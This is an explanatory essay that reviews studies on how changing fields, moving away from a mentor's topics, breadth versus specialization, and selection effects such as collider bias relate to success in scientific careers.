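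Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference between pivoters and non-pivoters in how many papers they published after enrolling or how often they were cited. Pivoters were also not reliably more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort, so there is little sign that pivoting is a risk that brings great success to a few. The researchers matched students to publication records by name and assumed that the 28% they couldn't find had published nothing. Any errors in this matching would make a real difference harder to detect.

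Selection complicates all of these comparisons and can bias them in either direction. Pivoters had slightly lower undergraduate grades on average (about 3.53, compared with 3.61), so some of the raw gap in admissions reflects weaker applications. The main estimate adjusts for grades, but pivoters may also have differed in ways that applications don't record, such as how sure they were about what to study.

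To check for this, the researchers looked at 9,575 applications from people who applied to several programs in the same year. They compared programs at different distances from the same applicant's degree and found a penalty of about 0.6 points for the average pivot. That is close to the main estimate but too imprecise to rule out zero, although the other two measures show significant penalties.

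Selection biases comparisons of admitted students in favor of pivoters. If a committee scores each applicant's transcript and letters and subtracts a point for a pivot, a pivoter admitted with the same transcript as a classmate must have had stronger letters, unless the classmate scored well above the cutoff. If the committee is good at judging applicants, admitted pivoters are therefore better than their transcripts suggest, and changing fields may be a real disadvantage even when their publication records match their classmates'. Xiang and colleagues therefore think the true penalties after enrollment are probably larger than their estimates.

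We can use the same reasoning to test roughly whether committees are simply prejudiced. If they held pivoters to a higher standard for no good reason, the few they admitted should have outperformed their classmates. Instead, those students published about as much and graduated more slowly, which fits the view that students who change fields have to catch up. The test is imperfect because it compares average students, while prejudice would mainly affect applicants near the admission cut-off.

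### Moving away from a mentor's topics

Most doctoral students stay in one field but still have to decide how closely to follow their supervisor. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, using more than 500,000 mentor-trainee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The pairs involve about 80,000 scientists, so many people appear in several pairs.

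For each trainee and mentor, the researchers drew a network of both people's papers. They linked two papers if a later paper cited both, which suggests that the two are on related subjects. The distance between two papers is the smallest number of links that connects them, and the distance between the trainee and the mentor is the average distance between each of her papers and each of his. For example, if each has two papers, and her first is one link from one of his and two from the other, while her second is three and four links away, the average distance is 2.5.

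In all three fields, trainees' total citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. Xing and colleagues found the same inverted U when they used the wording of titles and abstracts to measure distance instead, so the pattern doesn't depend on how people cite. It also held after they adjusted for productivity, career length and the mentor's own citations. But distance and these other factors together explained only 16–20% of the variation between scientists, so distance from the mentor can't account for much of the difference in their success.

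They also sorted each trainee's topics by whether the mentor had published on them. Trainees in the top 20% by citations usually worked on both their mentors' topics and new ones. They were more likely than trainees in general to have a substantial share of new topics, but less likely to have a share above roughly three-quarters.

They also found that trainees who surpassed their mentors tended to start in the mentor's "secondary" topics, those on which the mentor had published relatively little. In chemistry, about 37% of trainees earned more citations than their mentors in secondary topics but not in primary ones, and only 1% did the reverse. Much of this gap follows from how the topics are defined. Primary topics are those with most of the mentor's papers, and more papers bring more citations, so the mentor will be hard to overtake there whether or not the topics are good for a trainee.

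The study also provides little evidence about when to move away, because it measures distance over both people's whole careers. A trainee who stays close to her mentor for fifteen years and then leaves his topics altogether could have the same average distance as one who moves halfway at once. Citations give some indication of the usual order. In their first ten years, trainees earned most of their citations on topics they shared with their mentors, and new topics took about twenty years to overtake the mentor's primary ones.

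*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026) measured how closely bioscience trainees kept to their mentors' topics early on, then counted their later papers in highly cited journals. Each 0.1 increase in this continuity went with 3.7% more such papers in years 4–10 and 2.5% more in years 6–20, although another model showed no clear relationship in the later period. When the researchers measured continuity and output over the same years, the relationship was positive in the short term but negative over longer periods.

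That pattern would make sense if it helps to stay close to a mentor at first and branch out later. But it could also result from early success. A scientist whose early work goes well can hire people and enter new areas, so she would publish more and move further from her mentor without either causing the other.

Everyone in Xing and colleagues' sample had published at least 20 papers, and their main career analyses include only people whose careers lasted at least thirty years. As they acknowledge, this leaves out trainees who tried to become independent early and then quit research. If large early moves lead more people to quit, the best distance for a new student may be smaller than the best distance found in the study.

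A trainee can change topic without giving up her mentor's contacts. In the same study, those who shared more collaborators with their mentors had more impact in all three fields, but writing many papers with the mentor beyond the first five years was associated with less impact in chemistry and neuroscience. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) found a similar pattern among computer scientists in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*. Five years after graduating, those who had stopped writing with their advisors almost immediately had an average h-index of 24, compared with 20 for those who carried on. An h-index of 24 means 24 papers with at least 24 citations each. But those who stopped had already been more independent as students, when they wrote 49% of their papers with their advisors, compared with 69% for the others. Stopping may therefore have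 been more a sign of independence than a cause of success.

### Changing topic as a postdoc

A postdoctoral position is a natural time to change topic, because most people have to find a new job anyway. *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025) discusses a study by Duan and colleagues of about 45,000 people in 19 disciplines, based on data from a professional networking site. People who changed topic moderately between the doctorate and the postdoc had more initial career success than those who did not change, with an effect size of 0.54.

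The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If success follows a normal distribution, 0.54 means that the average person who made a moderate change did better than about 70% of those who made none. This is a large difference for career research. Moving to another country had an effect size of only 0.14, and moving to one of the ten most prestigious universities had an effect size near zero.

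Duan and colleagues conclude that changing direction helps, but not if the change is too large. One possible reason is that someone who spends the first of two or three postdoc years learning a new field has less time to produce a high-impact paper. In their study, publishing such a paper during the postdoc raised the chance of a faculty job from below 60% to above 65%, even for people who had published a strong paper as doctoral students.

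The comparison doesn't show that changing topic caused the advantage. A new topic often comes with a new laboratory, new methods and a new mentor, any of which might help. Youyou and Feng connect the result to earlier work by Liénard and colleagues, who found that having doctoral and postdoctoral mentors with very similar expertise can hold a career back. That suggests the advantage may come from combining two kinds of training. It may also reflect who is able to move, since a student with several good offers can choose a laboratory that does something new, while a student without offers may have to stay.

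### Frequent switching, early and late

A scientist might also go back and forth between several topics. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied this among 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. Most physicists had only three or four sizable topics.

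The switching probability is the share of pairs of consecutive papers that are on different topics. It measures how often someone alternates between topics, not how far she moves. The table shows this for three physicists who each write four papers on topic A and four on topic B. The last column gives J, the measure of topic change that Jia and colleagues used. Here it compares the first four papers with the last four.

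| Order of papers | Switches | Switching probability | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A B B B B | 1 of 7 | 14% | 1 |
| A A B B A A B B | 3 of 7 | 43% | 0 |
| A B A B A B A B | 7 of 7 | 100% | 0 |

A physicist who changes topic once and never goes back has the lowest switching probability and the highest J, so evidence against frequent switching doesn't count against a single early change of topic.

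Zeng and colleagues studied 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers each. On average, these physicists switched topics more often as their careers went on, until about the twentieth year. The 10% who published most over their careers switched less than others during their first twelve years or so, and more afterward. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. The patterns were similar in a separate set of computer scientists.

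This is nearly the opposite of the best strategy in the simple search models, which is to explore first and settle later. Zeng and colleagues suggest that young scientists avoid switching because failure is too risky for them. Evidence on tenure fits this explanation. In *Tenure and research trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed 12,000 American faculty members in 15 disciplines and found that their publication rates peaked just before tenure and that they produced more novel work after it. Producing novel work isn't the same as changing topic, but scientists seem to take more of both kinds of risk once their jobs are safer.

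Seniority could also produce the pattern without any change in attitude. A professor with several students working on different problems will publish more papers than one without them, and consecutive papers will more often be on different topics. Zeng and colleagues tried to allow for this by dropping papers for which a scientist deserved little of the credit, and the pattern remained. However, they assigned credit using citation patterns, which can't show who learned the new topic.

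They also conclude that frequent early switching may harm a career, and recommend that funders encourage young scientists to stay with their current topics. The evidence for this is weak, because unproductive people have more reason to switch. They acknowledge that a young scientist may keep changing topics because the work is uninteresting or too difficult. A grant that required her to continue might only keep her in work that doesn't suit her.

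### How far is a moderate move?

Xing et al. and Duan et al. both favor moderate change, but their results can't be combined into a recommended distance because one study measures distance from a mentor's work over a whole career and the other measures a change between two jobs. Researchers also apply the label "moderate" after finding where success is highest, so whenever success rises and then falls with distance, the best distance will be called moderate. This tells a student little unless she can place her own options on the same scale.

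The average pivot in the admissions study is probably a bigger change than most of these moves, since a change of topic within neuroscience would not count as a pivot there. So a moderate change of topic could help scientists within a field even if a move between fields slows down doctoral students. Zeng and colleagues' results are compatible with both effects, since a physicist can make either kind of move once and still have a low switching probability.

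None of these studies compares the same move at different ages. Hill and colleagues came closest by comparing the pivot penalty across levels of experience, and they did not find a smaller penalty for beginners.

Beginners do have longer to benefit from a change of direction. Suppose the physicist from the last section, who publishes two papers a year, moves permanently to a topic that raises her chance of a hit by 1 percentage point per paper. At the beginners' rate (5.0 points for a full pivot), she loses about 0.14 hit papers by moving but gains 0.6 over thirty years. If she instead moves with ten years left, at the rate for experienced scientists (3.1 points), she loses only 0.09 but gains only 0.2. The early move is therefore worth about four times as much to her (0.46 hit papers compared with 0.11), even with the larger loss.

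## Do generalists do better research than specialists?

Generalists tend to publish fewer papers than specialists, but their papers may be more likely to change the direction of later work. Which group does better depends on the definition of success and on whether breadth is measured within a single paper, over a few years or over a whole career.

### Why scientists have become more specialized

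Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that specialization grows because knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study longer, which leaves less time for research, or learn a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

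Jones tested the argument on American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade.
- The chance that a solo inventor's next patent was in a different technological area fell by about 6% per decade. (He left out teams here because a team can enter a new area just by adding a member.)

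He also estimated how much earlier knowledge each patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change areas afterward. But inventors in areas that built on more knowledge were hardly any older at their first patent. The average age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones argues that this is because people choose their fields, and few would enter one that required many extra years of study for the same income. Instead, he argues, they learn a narrower part of the field.

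Jones could find ages for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. His results also don't show that specialists do better research. In his model, broader knowledge makes an inventor more creative, and people specialize because breadth takes too long to acquire.

### Breadth over a whole career

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, compared generalists with specialists using 49 million publications. They could not simply count each scientist's fields, because people who publish more papers usually cover more fields. Instead they measured how quickly the number of fields, *F*, grows with the number of papers, *N*:

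*F* ~ *N*^β

A scientist with a higher β enters new fields faster. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, which gives an increase of 17%. At these rates, Simon's number of fields would grow about 27-fold between his first paper and his hundredth, and Abbiendi's about threefold. Lin and colleagues define generalists as the quarter of scientists with the highest β and specialists as the quarter with the lowest.

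Their main result concerns 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. In every group, scientists became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they got older. But at every career stage, generalists were more likely than specialists to write one, and late in their careers they were about as likely to as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also published far fewer papers per year.

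Lin and colleagues suggest that moving between fields keeps scientists from relying on what they learned in training. Their evidence is that the work a generalist cites most often tends to be one she first cited later in her career. But generalists wrote more disruptive papers than specialists even at the start, before they had moved much, so moving can't explain the whole difference.

The 87,419 scientists are about 3% of those in the data with at least five papers. Many of the others had started too recently to have a 40-year career, but some had left research. If generalists who publish little are more likely to lose their jobs, the sample leaves out the people whose careers suffered most from breadth.

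The way β is measured may also explain part of the difference in output. Suppose a scientist starts in one field, has worked in ten by her 20th paper and never enters another. Her β, measured from her first paper to her latest, is 0.77 at her 20th paper and 0.5 at her 100th. So if scientists eventually run out of fields they want to enter, publishing more will make them look more specialized.

Lin and colleagues found that scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral advisors in breadth, based on data from 87,840 people, though an advisor's later students did so less. Advisors may pass on their way of working, but students who like breadth may also choose advisors who share that taste. Lin and colleagues also found that the share of generalists among new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines they examined, as one would expect from Jones's argument.

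### What the disruption index measures

The case for generalists rests heavily on the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a paper and its references. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Then

*D* = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If *i* is 60 and *j* and *k* are both 20, *D* is 0.4. If *k* rises to 1,000, *D* falls to about 0.04, although people cite the new paper exactly as before.

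Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the disruption index shows how far a paper has replaced its most cited reference. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced a rival model by Pauling and Corey, scores 0.96. A Human Genome Project paper with a similarly high citation count scores −0.017. Lin, Li and Wu also report a survey in which 20 scholars named papers that had either disrupted their fields or consolidated existing work. The index would rank a randomly chosen disruptive paper above a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time.

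That is good evidence that the index can sort famous papers, but most papers are not famous. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper with three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers ignore its references, the third cites them, and no other paper does. That is higher than the average of 0.21 for the papers the scholars had named as disruptive. They also cite a 2026 study by Leibel and colleagues, in which disruption scores did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own work.

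Missing data can also inflate the scores. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score by definition, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that databases may contain many such papers because of faulty records. According to *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), 4.3% of papers in one large database have a score of exactly 1, compared with 23.1% in another. Unless analysts remove them, papers with faulty records could make up much of the "most disruptive 5%."

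Disruption scores are also biased against recent papers. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes how reference lists have become several times longer over the past half century. A later paper is now more likely to share a reference with the paper it cites, which lowers the cited paper's score. Since generalists were more common in earlier decades, a comparison that doesn't fully adjust for publication date will favor them.

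Even the direction of a result can depend on how long researchers count citations. Lin, Li and Wu describe a dispute over whether small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Large teams looked more disruptive when researchers counted citations for five years, but the result reversed when they counted for more than about ten. *The Longevity of Innovation* counts citations for ten years, and its generalists write alone more often than its specialists, so its results could also depend on how long citations are counted.

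There is therefore fairly good evidence that generalists' papers are more often cited in place of the work they reference, at least among scientists with long careers, but much weaker evidence that those papers are better.

### Papers that combine fields

A scientist can also be broad within a single paper. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), a draft of a paper published in 2017, studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centers that work with industry. They scored about 32,000 articles by the fields of the works they cited:

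score = 1 − Σ *s*<sub>ij</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of references in field *i*, and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between fields *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. A paper with half its references in each of two fields scores 0.1 if the fields' similarity is 0.8, and 0.45 if their similarity is 0.1. Combining chemical and civil engineering therefore raises the score less than combining chemical engineering and anthropology.

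Scientists whose average interdisciplinarity score was 0.1 higher published about 7.7% fewer papers over their careers, but their papers received about 6.9% more citations each. Their total citations would therefore be about the same.

Leahey and colleagues also compared each scientist's output across years. In years when a scientist's average score was 0.1 higher, she published only about 1.4% fewer articles, so much of the 7.7% may reflect differences between scientists. But a difficult project can reduce output in the years before its paper appears, and a year-by-year comparison would miss that.

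The loss of output seems to come from doing the research rather than from getting it published. The loss was smaller when coauthors had worked together before, and papers that were more interdisciplinary did not spend longer under review at the two journals the researchers checked. In the most interdisciplinary fields, such as the life sciences, there was little or no loss.

Citations also varied more among a scientist's interdisciplinary papers than among her others, so she had both more hits and more flops. The pivot penalty concerns papers far from a scientist's earlier work, which Hill and colleagues found were especially rare among the most cited. But a biophysicist who has combined biology and physics for twenty years can write a highly interdisciplinary paper that is close to her earlier work.

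Too much breadth in a single paper may also be a drawback. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (Chakraborty, 2017) found that computer science papers with a balance of disciplinary and interdisciplinary content had the most impact, while papers at either extreme generally had little. *The Longevity of Innovation* likewise found that papers citing more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive. This could partly be an artifact of how disruption is measured, because papers that cite more fields probably have longer reference lists. But all-generalist teams were still more disruptive than other teams whose papers cited the same number of fields.

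### Concentration and accumulated experience

A specialist may do well because she concentrates on one topic or because she has done a lot of work on it. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, tried to separate the two using 992,519 biomedical papers by teams of two to eleven people. In his example, a postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplants is more specialized than a professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other topics, but the professor has more experience with the topic.

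In a simplified version of Alnor's measures, each researcher's record is an arrow whose length along each axis is the number of papers on that topic. Specialization is the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the topic of the new paper. Experience is how far the arrow extends in the new paper's direction. For a new paper on heart transplants, and treating the professor's other work as a single topic, the scores are:

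| | Specialization | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc (5 papers on transplants) | 1 | 5 |
| Professor (25 on transplants, 25 on another topic) | 25 ÷ √(25² + 25²) = 0.71 | 25 |

Alnor found that teams one standard deviation above average in specialization were 55% more likely to write a hit paper than teams one standard deviation below average. For experience, the difference was 133%.

He then compared papers that the same team published in the same year, which removes differences in talent and seniority. The odds of a hit were 50% higher for the more specialized paper and 109% higher for the one with more experience behind it. This comparison can't support Alnor's conclusion that experience matters more, because papers by the same team in the same year share the team's record, so each paper's experience score is its specialization score multiplied by the same constant. The 109% is for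 papers whose scores differ about tenfold, and the 50% is for a difference of about threefold. For a threefold difference, Alnor's estimate for experience implies odds only about 41% higher.

The comparison does show that teams do better on topics closer to their previous work, which agrees with the pivot penalty. But it doesn't show that a broad career is harmful. Writing 25 papers on other subjects didn't make the professor know less about heart transplants, although she might have learned more if she had written all 50 papers on that topic.

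### First jobs after an interdisciplinary dissertation

A more immediate question for doctoral students is whether breadth affects their chances of getting a job. *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020) examined about 688,000 people who earned American doctorates between 2001 and 2016. It counted a dissertation as interdisciplinary if its author named a second field. The two fields could be neighbors, such as civil and mechanical engineering, or belong to different broad areas, such as chemistry and biotechnology.

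| Dissertation | Average pay in first year | Took a postdoc | Went into industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | $63,673 | 41% | 17% |
| Neighboring fields | $57,000 | 52% | 14% |
| Distant fields | $63,547 | 42% | 16% |

Only the students who combined neighboring fields earned noticeably less. They were also more likely to take postdocs, which usually pay less than jobs in industry. The differences in pay shrank when Kniffin and colleagues controlled for field and type of job. Low pay in the first year may also be a poor guide to a career, since a postdoc can lead to a permanent research position.

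Life scientists who combined distant fields earned more than those who stayed in one field ($57,677 compared with $52,883), but engineers who did so earned less ($68,916 compared with $75,065). This may be because a second field often leads to better-paid work for life scientists, while engineers are already well paid for what they know. But students choose their own topics, as Kniffin and colleagues acknowledge, and some may have chosen a second field with a better-paid job in mind.

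Alnor's review of earlier research describes two studies of sociologists by Leahey and colleagues. Specialists published and earned more than sociologists with broader research, but had worse prospects of promotion.

### Focused at any one time, broad over a career

Scientists can also specialize in one field for several years and then move to another. The table shows three ways to write nine papers over three periods, with each letter standing for a field.

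| Papers in each period | Fields per period | Fields over the career |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, AAA, AAA | 1 | 1 |
| ABC, ABC, ABC | 3 | 3 |
| AAA, BBB, CCC | 1 | 3 |

The second and third scientists would appear equally broad in a study that counts fields over the whole career, while the first and third would appear equally specialized in a study of a single period.

Two of the studies that Alnor reviews measured specialization both at a given time and over a whole career, and found that researchers did best when they specialized at any one time but changed subjects over their careers. Chakraborty and colleagues (2015) found that the computer scientists with the greatest impact worked in a variety of fields over their careers but in only one or two at a time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues (2022) divided biomedical researchers' careers into three-year windows. Researchers had more impact when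 they specialized within a window and when they changed subjects between windows, but specializing over the whole career brought no such benefit.

This fits the pivot penalty if the penalty fades once a scientist's recent work is on the new topic. Someone who works on A, B and C at once gains experience in each more slowly.

As with moving away from a mentor's topics, success may make this pattern possible rather than result from it. Even if the pattern improves research, a student could follow it whether she commits to her first topic at once or tries several before choosing.

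## Is the success of people who explored first a product of selection?

Selection alone could produce the best-known evidence that top performers explored first, though exploring may still be useful. A study that includes only successful people can make exploration seem helpful when it makes no difference, and sometimes when it does harm.

### Nobel laureates and the scientists just below them

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adult performers of international standing, including scientists, athletes, chess players and opera composers. The very best had practiced more disciplines when young and made slower early progress than people who ended up just below them. This extended a pattern the researchers had reported for athletes in 2022.

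Three of the datasets compare Nobel laureates with other eminent scientists.

| Laureates | Compared with | What the data cover |
|---|---|---|
| 45 German laureates in the sciences | 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award | Student scholarships, age at first full professorship, experience in other disciplines and professions |
| 510 laureates in the sciences | 2,900 scientists honored by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences | Other professions and hobbies outside science |
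| 330 laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who had not won | Citation rank over the 28 years before the prize or nomination |

The German laureates were less likely than the national award winners to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become full professors. The physics and chemistry laureates ranked below the nominees in citations at first and above them later. Laureates also had broader experience. The effect size was 0.58 for breadth and 0.41 for slower early progress. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the average laureate had broader experience than about 72% of the comparison group and slower early progress than about 66%. The effects were similar among athletes (0.51 and 0.43).

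Most of this breadth has little to do with trying out research topics. The comparison with 2,900 scientists covers only activities outside science, such as music or crafts, so a laureate who played the cello and studied one enzyme all her life would count as broad. The evidence about experience in other sciences and the figure of 0.41 for slow progress come only from the 45 German laureates.

A different weakness of the citation comparison is that it counts years back from the prize or nomination instead of forward from the start of a career. If the laureates won at 55 on average and the nominees were nominated at 60, the comparison would begin when the laureates were 27 and the nominees 32. The laureates would then look slow because they were younger.

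Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses to explain the pattern:

- **Search and match.** People who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. This is the idea of match quality from labor economics.
- **Enhanced learning capital.** Varied practice makes people better learners. They become more flexible, adapt to different kinds of teaching and find out which methods work for them.
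- **Limited risks.** People who don't concentrate on one discipline early are less likely to burn out, get injured or be stuck with something they no longer enjoy.

If the first hypothesis is right, a student who already knows which topic suits her best would gain nothing from exploring, but she could still gain if either of the other two is right. The review doesn't test the hypotheses against each other, but its evidence on hobbies fits the first one poorly, since playing the cello would hardly help a chemist find out which branch of chemistry suits her.

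### Why most stars weren't prodigies

Güllich and colleagues also report that early stars and adult stars are nearly 90% different people. For example, 18% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors also do so as seniors, and 28% of senior internationals had competed at that level as juniors. About one in eight of the athletes who reached either level reached both.

Early stars are much more likely than other people to become adult stars, but they make up a minority of adult stars largely because there are so few of them. Suppose 900 out of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors. If 18% of them also compete internationally as seniors, that makes 162. If those 162 are 28% of all senior internationals, another 417 or so must come from the remaining 99,100 athletes. An early star then has an 18% chance of reaching the senior international level, compared with about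 0.4% for anyone else.

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this. In countries with suitable records, they found that the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times higher for athletes who had reached junior ones. They still argue that elite programs should not select people for top early performance. In the example, a program with 900 places that admitted the early stars would include 162 future senior internationals, while one that admitted 900 of the others at random would include about four. Some of the early stars may have succeeded because such programs trained them, but a program that turned them away would need another very good way to spot talent.

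The "slow" starters in the review were also slow only by the standards of other elite performers. Güllich and colleagues name the chess player Viswanathan Anand as less remarkable when young, but a commenter on The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* points out that he played for India's senior team at 15 and became national champion at 16. At age 14, the chess players who ranked in the world's top three in recent years were rated on average 62 points below those who ranked fourth to tenth in the world, though this comparison includes only 24 players.

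### How selection can reverse a relationship

The finding that most needs explaining is that the best performers started more slowly than those just below them. If a fast start helped, we would expect the opposite.

Imagine 1,000 people starting out in a field. Half of them start fast. Half of the fast starters grow strongly later, and so do half of the others. Anyone who starts fast, grows strongly, or does both enters the elite. Within the elite, 10% of the strong growers and 2% of the rest become world class.

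| | People | In the elite | World class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start, strong growth | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Fast start, weak growth | 250 | 250 | 5 |
| Slow start, strong growth | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Slow start, weak growth | 250 | 0 | 0 |

In the whole population, 6% of fast starters become world class (30 of 500), compared with 5% of slow starters (25 of 500). Within the elite, however, slow starters make up 45% of world-class performers (25 of 55) and 32% of the rest (225 of 695). A researcher who studied only the elite would find that the best had started more slowly than those just below them, and might advise young people not to hurry.

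The pattern arises because slow starters can enter the elite only if they improve a lot, while fast starters can enter without improving as much. A comparison within the elite therefore leaves out the slow starters who didn't improve enough to enter it.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Elite status is a "collider" because two causes, the fast start and the later growth, lead to it. When researchers look only at people who share the effect, the causes can become negatively related even if they are independent in the population. This is also called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Two unrelated illnesses can appear related among hospital patients because either one can put a person in the hospital. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) deals with cases like this one, where a person either has or lacks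 each trait.

A fast start can also be a large advantage and still look like a handicap in comparisons within the elite. Suppose it raised a strong grower's chance of becoming world class from 10% to 16%. In the whole population, 9% of fast starters would then become world class, compared with 5% of slow starters. But slow starters would make up 36% of the world class and only 33% of the rest of the elite.

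Selection can produce differences as large as those in the review, so their size doesn't rule it out. Suppose that a quarter of people grow strongly, that 8% of these become world class, and that nobody else does. Fast and slow starters then have the same 2% chance of becoming world class. Yet slow starters make up half of the world class and only 19% of the rest of the elite. A standard formula converts this difference to an effect size of about 0.8, twice the 0.41 that Güllich and colleagues found for laureates.

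The same reasoning applies to exploration if early specialization helps people start fast, as the data on young athletes suggest. Specialists could then enter the elite through an early lead, while most explorers would have to enter through later growth. Explorers in the elite would therefore tend to grow more than specialists in the elite, even if exploring had not helped them grow. However, some explorers also start fast and some specialists start slowly, so selection on early success would usually create a smaller difference in breadth than in speed. The laureate data show a larger difference in breadth. Breadth may have some benefit of its own, or the result may reflect the different samples and measures behind the two figures.

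### Published objections and the defense

Researchers and bloggers raised this objection within days of the review's publication. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review had conditioned on a collider, and noted that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. Being short doesn't help anyone play basketball, but a short player has to be exceptionally skilled to get into the league. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that the negative relationship among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection."

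The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* shows more generally that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors of success among elite performers. Its evidence comes from simulations and from data that follow chess players and athletes over time. The result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. According to the preprint, focusing on the elite can also make weak positive and weak negative effects look the same.

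The laureate comparisons start with elite adults, so a commenter on The Common Reader goes too far in describing the review as selecting people for both early and adult success. The commenter argues that starting with elite adults and looking back would have avoided the problem, but whether it does depends on how people reach each level.

In the simplest case, the best adult performers would also have had the better start. Suppose early and adult performance both follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and researchers compare the top 1% of adults with the next 4%. Because both groups are chosen purely by adult performance, the top group would have started an average of 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the next group 0.96.

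The order can reverse if early success itself gets people into the comparison group. For instance, an academy might elect a scientist on the reputation of her brilliant early papers, even if she did nothing comparable later. It can also reverse if growth matters more for reaching the very top than for reaching the level below, as in the example with 1,000 people. Either is plausible for Nobel laureates, but neither the review nor its critics have shown how much of the laureate result is due to selection.

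Güllich and colleagues don't discuss collider bias in the main text of their review, and they do not appear to have answered the objection in print since. They do address two other statistical problems, restriction of range and regression to the mean. Restriction of range makes a relationship harder to see among people who differ little in the trait being studied. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the *Journal of Expertise*, calls it "a lurking threat" in its title. For example, height could matter a great deal to basketball performance in the general population but be only weakly related to it among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with extreme results at one time to have less extreme results at another.

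They reply that neither problem would produce a negative relationship between early and adult performance, or make the same kind of practice predict success among juniors and failure among seniors. This is reasonable, since both problems normally shrink a relationship toward zero without reversing it. But it doesn't answer the objection about colliders, because collider bias can reverse a relationship.

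The rest of their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations either. Güllich and colleagues point out that higher early performance and more practice in one discipline predict better results among young people and among adults below the elite, while the reverse holds at the very top. They take this to mean that the best performers develop differently, but selection would create the same contrast. They also stress that the pattern is consistent across domains, but sports, chess and science all filter people on success, so the same bias could produce the pattern in each.

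Selection is slightly less of a problem for the evidence on operas. It covers 911 operas by the 59 most renowned composers and measures how successful each opera was, so it includes their failures. Operas did better when the composer had written more works across all genres, and worse when he had written more in the same genre. But the sample leaves out composers who tried many genres and never became famous.

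The results are still useful for choosing among people who have already reached the elite. In the first example, 10% of the slow starters in the elite become world class, compared with 6% of the fast starters. A committee choosing between two established scientists might therefore be right to favor the one who rose more slowly. But a student who deliberately started slowly would lower her chance of reaching the elite.

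The objection also doesn't undermine the finding that early and adult stars are mostly different people. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* recommends that parents and coaches accept that late developers are common at the top, but be wary of claims that early success or specialization holds people back. For a doctoral student, this means that slow progress in the first few years doesn't rule out an outstanding career, although fast progress would still be a better sign.

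### What hot streaks add

The second well-known finding is about when scientists have hot streaks, which are short runs of high-impact work. Liu and colleagues (2021) studied 20,040 scientists with at least 20 papers, 4,377 film directors with at least 15 films, and 2,016 artists with at least 15 artworks, all with careers of at least ten years. They used machine learning and citation networks to sort each person's work into topics or styles, then compared how varied it was before and during the hot streak.

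According to Güllich and colleagues, hot streaks consistently followed several years of work in other disciplines, genres or styles. Liu and colleagues found that people became more focused once the streak began. Hot streaks were associated with exploring and then focusing, but not with either alone.

This is better evidence than the laureate comparison in one respect, because it compares different periods in the same person's career. A scientist's lasting talent can't explain why her hot streak began in one year and not another. The result also fits the search models, in which exploration helps only if the scientist stops exploring and uses what she has found.

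But the focus may be a result of success. Suppose several scientists each try a series of topics. One gets a striking result and keeps working on it, while the others get nothing and move on. Only she has a hot streak, and only her career shows exploration followed by focus. That pattern would then accompany success even if the decision to focus contributed nothing, and a scientist who made herself focus on an ordinary topic would not get the same benefit.

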